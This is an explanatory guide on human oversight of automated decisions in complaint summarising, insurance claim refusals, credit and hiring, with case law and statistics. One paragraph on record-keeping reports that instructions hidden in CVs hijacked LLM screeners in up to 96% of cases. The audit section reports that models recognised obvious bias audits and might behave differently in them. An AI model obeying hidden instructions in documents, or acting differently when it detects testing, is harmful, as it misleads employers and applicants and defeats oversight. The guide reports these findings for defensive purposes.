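### How many summaries to compare with the full text

Suppose the bank receives 5,000 complaints a month and compares a random 200 summaries with the originals. At ten minutes each, this takes about 33 hours. The checkers should list the important facts in each letter before they open its summary, because the summary may influence what they look for. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten categories of error for summaries of financial texts, such as a wrong number or a dropped "not". The only category for omissions is limited to lost qualifiers such as "possibly", so the bank should add one for missing facts.

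Human checkers also make mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined cases in two standard datasets where two models agreed with each other but contradicted the human labels. Adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of these cases in one dataset and 87% in the other, although they tended to treat any inconsistency as an error. The bank could run a model judge on the same 200 summaries and have a second person review the cases where the judge and the checker disagree.

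If the checkers find serious errors in 12 of the 200 summaries, the best estimate of the error rate is 6%, or 300 complaints a month. The true rate is probably between about 3.5% and 10%, or 175 to 510 complaints. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 75 complaints a month. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the sample size, so the bank would need to check 600 summaries and find no serious errors to conclude that the rate is below 0.5%.

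A random sample contains few of the letters that matter most. If 8% of customers mention illness or hardship, about 16 of the 200 letters will do so. If the summaries omit this in four of the 16, the true omission rate could be anywhere between 10% and 50%. The bank should therefore check another 100 letters that mention illness or hardship. It must find them by searching the original letters, because a search of the summaries would miss the cases in which the model left the problem out.

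Rickman's method can reveal differences between groups. The bank takes 300 old letters, removes identifying details, and has the model summarise each letter twice, once as if a man had written it and once as if a woman had. Suppose that in 30 pairs only one summary includes the illness, the man's in 22 pairs and the woman's in eight. If the model treated both sexes alike, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

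Swapping names and pronouns works less well for customers who write in a second language, because their letters also differ in wording. The bank can instead check the summaries of 200 real letters from these customers and 200 from first-language writers. If 12% of summaries in one group and 6% in the other contain serious errors, the difference is just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance.

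## Reviewing claims that the system recommends refusing

The health insurer's triage tool condenses the file and, with the label "examine for refusal", suggests an outcome to the claims handler. If the handler follows a wrong label, a patient may lose money or treatment.

### Why paying and refusing need different safeguards

Some triage software checks the codes on a claim against rules that people wrote. Other software predicts from past patients' records how much care a new patient should need. Either kind can pay a claim, refuse it or pass it to a person.

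A person should read any claim that the software recommends refusing before the refusal goes out. If the software wrongly refuses €200, the patient loses the money and the insurer keeps it, and the insurer learns of the mistake only if the patient objects. The insurer itself loses the money when the software wrongly pays a claim, so it has a good reason to look for such mistakes, and it has all the records. It can therefore pay automatically, cap the amount and check a random sample afterwards.

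The effect of a refusal also depends on when it comes. If an insurer refuses to pay for a blood test the patient has already had, the patient gets an unexpected bill, which the insurer can still pay months later. But a patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home may have to leave before anyone hears the appeal.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, introduced a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", more than a decade ago. The investigative newsroom ProPublica described it in March 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former staff. A Cigna team listed the tests and treatments that the company accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim was for a test or treatment not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software refused payment and sent the refusal to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former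 Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 156 full-time doctors for two months. Alan Muney, who led the team, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would be inefficient and require many more medical directors.

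A traditional refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per refusal.

One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. His case shows that a wrong refusal could survive an internal appeal, but not how often that happened.

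Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it built the system to speed up payment of routine claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list doesn't include the patient's medical record, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as a medical review. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". This could matter in Europe, because a list of codes written by people, like a credit formula with hand-set points, may fall outside the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

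Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about the 1.2 seconds. He did interpret the insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued, as Drozd summarized it, that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this conflicts with the plans' plain language.

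Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that covered the treatments. Cigna's process may therefore have been unlawful even if many of the refusals were correct.

Drozd did weigh evidence on whether PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter for every PxDx refusal and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx hadn't handled those three claims. Another plaintiff's 2016 refusal letter mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what it was only from ProPublica's 2023 article, so merely naming a system in a letter doesn't give the patient much notice. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients in other cases also struggle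 to prove that software was involved.

*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 and the patients reply by 15 March. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx broke the law.

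### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool uses the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares the patient with a database of 6 million others and predicts a discharge date.

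The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal health insurance mainly for older Americans. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying on the predicted date, over the objections of patients' own doctors, and disciplined staff who departed from the prediction. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family paid about $150,000 for another year of care.

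HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, says that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a predicted 20-day stay, that is about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one stay, but only by shortening others.

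UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*). UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, says that medical directors make the decisions according to Medicare's criteria (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

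Judge John Tunheim ruled on 13 February 2025 that federal law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two contract claims continue because the court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* says these include records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) explains that the court allowed this because the plan documents stated that clinicians would make the decisions.

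The latest order, which a magistrate judge issued on 1 September 2026, is procedural. It lets UnitedHealth amend its formal answer and gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court has found that nH Predict decided anyone's claim or that its predictions were wrong.

In both cases, the legal claims that survived rest largely on the insurers' promises that a clinician would decide. A European insurer that writes "our doctors decide every medical refusal" in its policy could face a similar argument under national contract law.

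### What a high reversal rate can prove

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% "error rate", which is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 200 patients appeal, and the insurer reverses 180 of the appealed refusals. If every appeal reaches the right result, all four rows of the table fit these figures.

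| Refusals that were wrong | Wrongly refused patients who appeal | Rightly refused patients who appeal | How much likelier wrongly refused patients are to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 1.8% | 0.02% | 81 times |
| 50,000 (50%) | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 times |
| 90,000 (90%) | 0.2% | 0.2% | Equally likely |
| 95,000 (95%) | 0.19% | 0.4% | About half as likely |

The reversal rate equals the overall error rate only if rightly and wrongly refused patients are equally likely to appeal. Patients with strong evidence and a supportive doctor probably appeal more often, which would make the overall error rate lower than 90%. But the frailest patients may have the strongest claims and the least energy to pursue them, which would raise it. The appeals prove only that at least 180 refusals, or 0.18%, were wrong.

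That minimum becomes useful when more people appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. Appeals therefore overturned at least 9.6% of the refusals, or about 307,000. Some reversals may reflect new documents rather than a mistake in the original review. Others may be tactical. According to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of approving late-stage appeals so that nobody completes the appeals process required before a lawsuit.

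The complaint's figure of 0.2% is also uncertain. PBS News Hour reported that the same share of 49 million refusals by health insurers in 2021 was appealed, far below the 12% for Medicare Advantage. The figures cover different groups of refusals, so only UnitedHealth's own records can show how many of the patients in this case appealed.

Comparisons with other insurers help a little. The newsletter cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. This two-point gap is weak evidence that naviHealth did worse than the rest. A random sample of refusals would be much better because it wouldn't depend on who chose to appeal. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen refusals with the full medical record and found 40 wrong, the true error rate would probably be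 between 7% and 13%.

### The American rules on who may refuse

Before California legislated on AI, section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd applied this rule to PxDx. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, added rules for software to the same section. Reed Smith reported after the Cigna ruling that more states were proposing laws on AI in claims review, and several have since adopted them.

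| Rule | Applies from | What it requires for medical refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | 1 January 2024 | A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise reviews the refusal, and the insurer considers the patient's own circumstances |
| California, SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | Software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not refuse, delay or change care |
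| Texas, SB 815 | 1 September 2025 | An automated system may not make the refusal, wholly or partly |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | 1 January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for the refusal |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent judgement |

The word "sole" in Nebraska's law leaves the same gap as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR when a person reviews a claim only nominally. Texas closes that gap by also covering decisions the system makes in part, but it is unclear whether labelling a claim "examine for refusal" counts as making part of the decision. Arizona's law addresses PxDx most directly because it regulates how the doctor reviews the claim as well as who signs the refusal. None of these laws sets a minimum review time per claim.

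State laws also leave out many patients. Drozd ruled that federal law on employee benefits doesn't expressly override California's section, because the section regulates insurance. That reasoning doesn't help people whose employer pays claims from its own funds and hires an insurer only to administer them. Medicare Advantage patients depend mainly on federal rules, as Tunheim's ruling illustrates.

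The federal agency that runs Medicare explained in 2024 that, under its rules, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone. The agency later proposed separate rules on AI but left them out of the final regulation it issued in April 2025. The general duties therefore apply to nH Predict as they would to a paper guideline. Legislators and the agency often revise these rules, so an insurer should check the current text before designing a process around them.

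### What EIOPA expects in Europe

EU law has no general rule requiring a clinician to make medical refusals. If the Commission's exclusion for claims management covers the triage tool, the AI Act's human oversight duties don't apply either. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, has addressed this gap in an opinion. *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, a newsletter article on the draft, says the opinion covers AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the Act.

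EIOPA published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) on 6 August 2025 and addressed it to national supervisors. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) notes that the opinion creates no new rules. The opinion interprets existing law for AI, including the Insurance Distribution Directive, the GDPR and Solvency II, which governs how insurers manage risk. A patient can't sue an insurer for ignoring the opinion, but a supervisor can use it to judge whether the insurer meets its duties under those laws.

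EIOPA wants insurers to match their safeguards to the risk. A tool that uses diagnoses and affects access to treatment belongs near the strict end. For the triage tool, the main expectations come to this:

- **Oversight.** The board remains responsible, named staff have defined roles throughout the tool's life, and reviewers receive training that fits their task.
- **Explanation.** The insurer can explain the tool's influence on an outcome, in detail to supervisors and in plain language to patients. If the model is hard to explain, it adds other safeguards, such as closer human review.
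- **Records.** It documents the data, the modelling choices and the tests well enough for somebody else to trace and reproduce the results.
- **Redress.** Patients can complain and have the insurer correct a mistake.

The opinion's first annex contains a template for the records. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, describes it as the closest any regulator has come to a worked example of documentation for non-life pricing models. A claims team would have to adapt it, because a medical refusal, unlike a price, needs a doctor's reasons.

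EIOPA's expectations overlap with Article 14 of the AI Act, but they give the insurer more freedom to decide how much review is proportionate. EIOPA sets no number of claims per reviewer and gives patients no equivalent of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act. The insurer therefore needs its own rule on who reads a claim before it is refused.

### A procedure for refused claims

The basic rule is that the software may pay a claim but may not refuse one. This puts a person in the following places.

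| Stage | Who acts | What they read | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Claims handler | Claim form, codes and policy terms; the clinic's answer if a code is missing or doesn't fit | Payment, or the policy clause that excludes the claim, or referral to a doctor |
| Medical refusal | Doctor with relevant expertise | Medical notes, test results and the treating doctor's reasons, before seeing the label | The documents read, the criterion the patient doesn't meet, and why |
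| Letter | Claims handler | The doctor's reasons | A copy of the letter, with the reasons, the software's role, any missing evidence and the way to appeal |
| Appeal | A different doctor, who doesn't report to the first | The whole file and any new evidence, before the first doctor's reasons | The decision and, if it differs, the cause of the mistake |

Suppose the tool recommends refusing 2,000 claims a month. Handlers spend ten minutes on each, which takes 333 hours. They pay 1,000 of the claims, often because a clerk typed the wrong code. They refuse 300 under a clear exclusion in the policy and refer the other 700 to a doctor. At 15 minutes each, the doctors need 175 hours, a little more than one full-time post.

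If a handler costs €40 an hour and a doctor €100, a full review costs about €32. Paying a €25 claim is therefore cheaper than refusing it properly, and the insurer should set a limit below which it simply pays. Muney would reply that small unnecessary tests add up. An insurer worried about this can tell clinics in advance which diagnoses a test is covered for, and ask for a missing code before it refuses a claim.

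A useful record of a medical refusal is short:

> The claim is for 12 further physiotherapy sessions after a knee operation. I read the surgeon's letter of 4 May, the physiotherapist's notes of 2, 9 and 16 May, and section 7 of the policy. The surgeon recommended further sessions only if movement remained limited, and on 16 May the physiotherapist recorded full movement and no pain on stairs. I see no reason in the file for more sessions. The patient can send a new assessment if her condition has changed. I wrote the above before I saw that the software had marked the claim for refusal.

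A manager can check every statement in this record against the file.

If the patient is still receiving the care, the insurer should give notice of the refusal several days before payment ends and keep paying until it has decided the appeal. A predicted discharge date can prompt a review, but the doctor has to examine the patient's recent notes before anyone stops payment.

The insurer can plant errors, as described for the loan officers, to measure what share the doctors catch. Appeals supply real errors, and the insurer should sort each reversal by cause: a wrong code, new evidence, something the doctor overlooked, a misread policy or a faulty rule in the software. New evidence may only mean that the first letter should have asked for it. A faulty rule affects everyone it was applied to, so if one patient wins an appeal like van Terheyden's, the insurer should search the past year for refusals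 with the same test and diagnosis and reopen them without waiting for more appeals. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 19 similar patients wouldn't appeal for each one who did.

This kind of search finds only the types of error that somebody has already appealed. Each quarter, doctors should therefore also review a random sample of 200 refused claims that nobody contested, without seeing the first decision. This takes about 50 hours. The insurer pays any claims they would have allowed and uses the share of such claims to estimate how many uncontested refusals are wrong.

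The insurer must also correct the labels of all these claims in its records before it trains the model again.

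## Monitoring outcomes and acting on faults

When an insurer finds that it refused a claim by mistake, it can reopen similar refusals only if it recorded what led to each one. Employers and lenders need such records even more, because most people they reject never complain.

### What to record

| Record | Applicant ranking | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The CV as sent and as the software read it; the job description; for a language model, the full instructions | The application, the credit file as it stood that day, and the values calculated from both |
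| Outputs | Score, rank, stated reasons, version of the model | Score, reason codes, cut-off, version of the model |
| Reviewer's actions | Whether and for how long a recruiter had the file open; decision and reason | The same for the loan officer |
| Outcomes | Invitation, interview result, job offer, performance after a year | Loan or refusal, missed payments, default |
| Complaints | Requests for reasons, corrections, reversed rejections | Disputed debts, requests for human review, reversed refusals |

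All five records should carry the same case number, so that staff can trace a complaint back to the input that caused the problem. The employer should also log who changes the screening rules. When Roy and colleagues tested language models as CV screeners, requests hidden in the CVs succeeded in up to about 96% of cases. Clearly separating the CV text from the real instructions could cut this to under 6%. An employer that keeps only the fields extracted from a CV could never find a hidden request.

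According to the European Commission's copy of Article 26(6) of the AI Act, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is too short for the lender, which may need a year or two to find out whether a borrower defaults. The GDPR doesn't allow the lender to keep everything indefinitely, so it should set a period for each kind of record and write down the reason for it. The employer could delete the CVs once the time limit for discrimination claims against it has passed, and keep only anonymous totals for later comparisons.

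### Duties to monitor, suspend and report

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and pass relevant findings to the provider. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. According to its *Article 72* page, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for this plan. A provider that waits for the template may have only three months to complete it.

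A lender that complies with financial governance rules meets its monitoring duty as a deployer. If the lender is also the provider, it may build the monitoring required by Article 72 into its existing systems, as long as this protects people just as well. Discrimination law still applies in both cases, so the lender has good reason to compare refusals between groups.

Unlike the duty to suspend a risky system, the duty to report a serious incident has a fixed deadline. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement, which harms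 people in several member states.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits the fundamental-rights category to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system excluding applicants by sex or ethnicity, or a credit score excluding people from certain neighbourhoods. Refusing one borrower because of a stranger's debt would not count. It is unclear whether discrimination by a ranking tool sold across the EU is a widespread infringement, because the draft's examples of the collective interests at stake are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. Given this uncertainty, a cautious provider would plan for the two-day limit.

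Financial institutions that already report IT failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act have to report only one kind of serious incident under the AI Act, breaches of fundamental rights. This exemption saves lenders little work, because a faulty credit score is unlikely to cause any other kind.

### Comparing selection rates

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. Suppose the employer's 10,000 applicants are half men and half women, and it invites 300 men and 200 women. A smaller employer with 100 applicants of each sex invites six men and four women.

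| Employer | Men | Women | Ratio of women's rate to men's | Likely range of the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 300 of 5,000 (6%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Small | 6 of 100 (6%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 0.67 | 0.19 to 2.3 |

If sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as the large employer's would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 rounds. The small employer would see a split of six to four or worse in about three-quarters of rounds, so its ratio does not show that sex made a difference. At these rates, each group needs about 900 applicants before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A small employer can combine the results of several rounds if the tool and the jobs stay much the same.

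US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. EU law has no such figure. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for naming no measure of fairness. A ratio of 0.85 can therefore still deserve an investigation, particularly when the numbers are large.

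If a gap is too large to be chance, the employer should calculate the rates for each stage to look for the cause. Suppose the tool put 620 men and 380 women in the top 1,000, and recruiters then invited 300 of those men (48%) and 200 of those women (53%). The gap comes from the tool, because the recruiters invited a slightly higher share of the women, and that difference could be chance. The employer can then compare men and women with the same required qualifications. If the gap disappears among licensed nurses, for example, it may only reflect who holds a licence. If it remains, something else in the CVs is lowering women's ranks.

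The lender can compare approval rates in the same way. Groups can be treated unequally even when their approval rates are equal, if one group would repay more often. Teodorescu and colleagues therefore also list equalized opportunity, which for a lender would mean approving the same share of the people in each group who would repay. The lender can't calculate this share, because it doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid.

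### Drift

Drift is a change over time that makes a system's results less reliable or different from those its developers tested. The applicants may change, for instance when an advertising campaign attracts younger borrowers. The data may change, such as when a credit agency starts reporting yearly instead of monthly income. The meaning of a score can also change. In a recession, borrowers with a score of 600 may default twice as often as before.

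Lenders often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index. For each band of scores, they subtract the old share of applicants from the new one, multiply the difference by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and add up the results. They commonly treat a total below 0.1 as a sign that the applicant population is stable.

| Score | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
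|---|---|---|---|
| Below 570 | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| 570 to 649 | 35% | 40% | 0.007 |
| 650 and above | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Total | | | 0.043 |

The index suggests that little has changed, yet the lender now refuses 1,400 more people a month. It should also monitor the refusal rate directly. A change in the default risk that a score represents takes longer to notice, because the lender has to wait for defaults. Payments missed in the first three months give an earlier warning.

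In hiring, a sudden change in outcomes often comes from an update to the model. The employer can keep 200 old CVs with identifying details removed and score them again after every update. If their ranking changes, the model has changed, since the CVs are the same.

### When the outcome is missing

The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and training the next model only on accepted borrowers makes this gap worse. If the lender accepted recent immigrants only when they had very high incomes, the new model gets almost no information about immigrants with ordinary incomes.

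The most reliable partial remedy is to lend to a random selection of the people whom the lender would otherwise refuse. Suppose it lends to 200 applicants with scores between 540 and 569, and 50 of them default. At the earlier figures of €600 earned on a repaid loan and €4,000 lost on a default, the experiment costs €110,000. From the results, the lender can estimate that roughly 19% to 31% of applicants in this score range would default. If fewer than about 13% did, the loans would be profitable, and the lender should accept the whole group.

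Smaller loans would make the experiment cheaper. But EU lenders may lend only to people who are likely to meet their obligations, so an officer has to check that each borrower can afford the loan. This limits the experiment to people near the cut-off, and the lender still has to guess whether an applicant with a score of 450 would repay.

The lender could also find out through a credit agency whether refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, if it has a legal basis for using the data. Those borrowers aren't typical of refused applicants, since another lender saw a reason to accept them. The same problem affects loans that officers approve against the score. Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, usually from accepted applicants with similar characteristics, but nobody can check the estimate without lending to some refused applicants.

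Employers know even less, because they see only the work of people they hired. If recruiters find strong applicants in a random sample of low-ranked files, the employer can invite them to interview without telling the interviewers their rank. A few such interviews prove little, but the employer can combine the results from several hiring rounds.

### What audits of language models found

Before an employer has enough applicants for a selection-rate check, it can test a screening tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models this way, using about 6,000 real US job advertisements and 24,024 pairs per model. Each model output "yes" or "no" on whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

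The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, returned a yes more often for white-sounding names, by 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to three points. Most newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for either race or sex.

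Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. They fixed their main test before collecting any data. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, although they couldn't rule out a penalty when models ranked loan applicants. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference they measured. The models also recognised obvious audits almost every time, so such audits may not show how a model treats real applicants.

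Roy and colleagues tested for name bias using CVs with Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, among others, and found that names had little or no effect. A tool that treats all names alike can still be bad at recognising a good applicant. They also compared six ways of asking for a judgement and found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a simple pass or fail.

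Karvonen and Marks reported gaps of up to 12 points when their tests included realistic details, such as an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Changing how the models represent race and sex internally reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test. An employer that rents access to a closed model can't make this change itself and has to ask the provider.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when the advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. Wording that subtly excludes people lowered the scores of non-white applicants much more. The effect came mainly from explicit labels for the applicant's sex or race. Many CVs contain no such label, but some European applicants still state their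 sex or nationality.

These results differ partly because the audits tested different things, so they don't show how the employer's own tool behaves. The employer should test its tool with its real advertisements and realistic applications. Even a good test that changes only the names misses some discrimination. A tool that marks down career breaks treats Anna and Andreas alike if both took three years off, but it puts women at a disadvantage overall because more women than men take such breaks. Only a comparison of selection rates would reveal this effect.

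### New York City's bias-audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. For each sex and racial or ethnic category, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category.

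For tools that only give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each category that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised this method before the city adopted it, because it can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,500 of 5,000 women score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer invites only the top 500 scorers, 300 of whom are men.

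*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that audits under the law use historical data, which in some circumstances can come from other employers. The law also lets the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

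Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so when one publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has nothing to audit.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. The city struggled to identify breaches when employers didn't disclose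 their use of AI or publish an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Relying on complaints works badly here because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Colorado's replacement law

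Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements that were dropped, including duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, carry out yearly impact assessments and report discrimination to the state's Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, the new law, SB 26-189, will cover automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including those on jobs, loans and insurance.

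Companies must give notice of the tool and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the tool's role. On request, they must let people correct inaccurate data and offer meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that refuses a review because of its cost must support this with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law does not cover tools used only to summarise material for a human reviewer, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), so it probably would not cover the bank's complaint summariser.

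Colorado adopted the detailed rules for its AI law on 19 November 2026, but a federal court order temporarily prevents the Attorney General from enforcing the law while a lawsuit continues. Individuals can't sue under the law, but according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026), it affects how courts divide fault between developers and users in discrimination cases. Colorado has moved from preventing harm to groups towards helping individuals who object, so an applicant can use the law to correct a wrong date in her file but not to discover that the tool ranks women lower.

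### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers overrule a system, but this rate doesn't show whether the review works. If officers at two lenders both overrule 21 of every 1,000 recommendations, one group may still be catching more of the system's errors than the other.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 16 | 15 |
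| Correct recommendations overruled | 5 | 6 |
| Errors left | 9 | 91 |

Lender A has a good system and attentive officers, while Lender B's officers let most errors through. The only ways to tell them apart are to plant errors and see whether officers catch them, or to have a random sample of cases decided independently.

Changes in the rate are more informative than its level. If it falls from 6% to 1% in the month when the lender doubles the caseload, and the model hasn't changed, the officers are probably reading less of each file. Large differences between officers who receive similar files are also worth investigating, because they suggest the officers apply different standards.

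### When to investigate, restrict or stop

As with planted-error tests, the organisation should set its alarm levels before it sees the results. If the employer makes 20 comparisons a month and investigates every gap that chance would produce one time in 20, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a month. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) warns that a threshold that is too sensitive gives reviewers too many cases, and one that is too lax misses harm. It also reports that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another. The figures below are therefore starting points that each organisation should adjust to its own cases.

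| Response | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A group's gap would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 checks, or less than once in 20 in two consecutive checks; the refusal rate changes by a fifth; the override rate halves or doubles; two upheld complaints have the same cause; the provider updates the model | A named person finds the cause within ten working days |
| Restrict | Staff confirm a fault and can identify every affected case | A person decides those cases without the score while the tool handles the rest |
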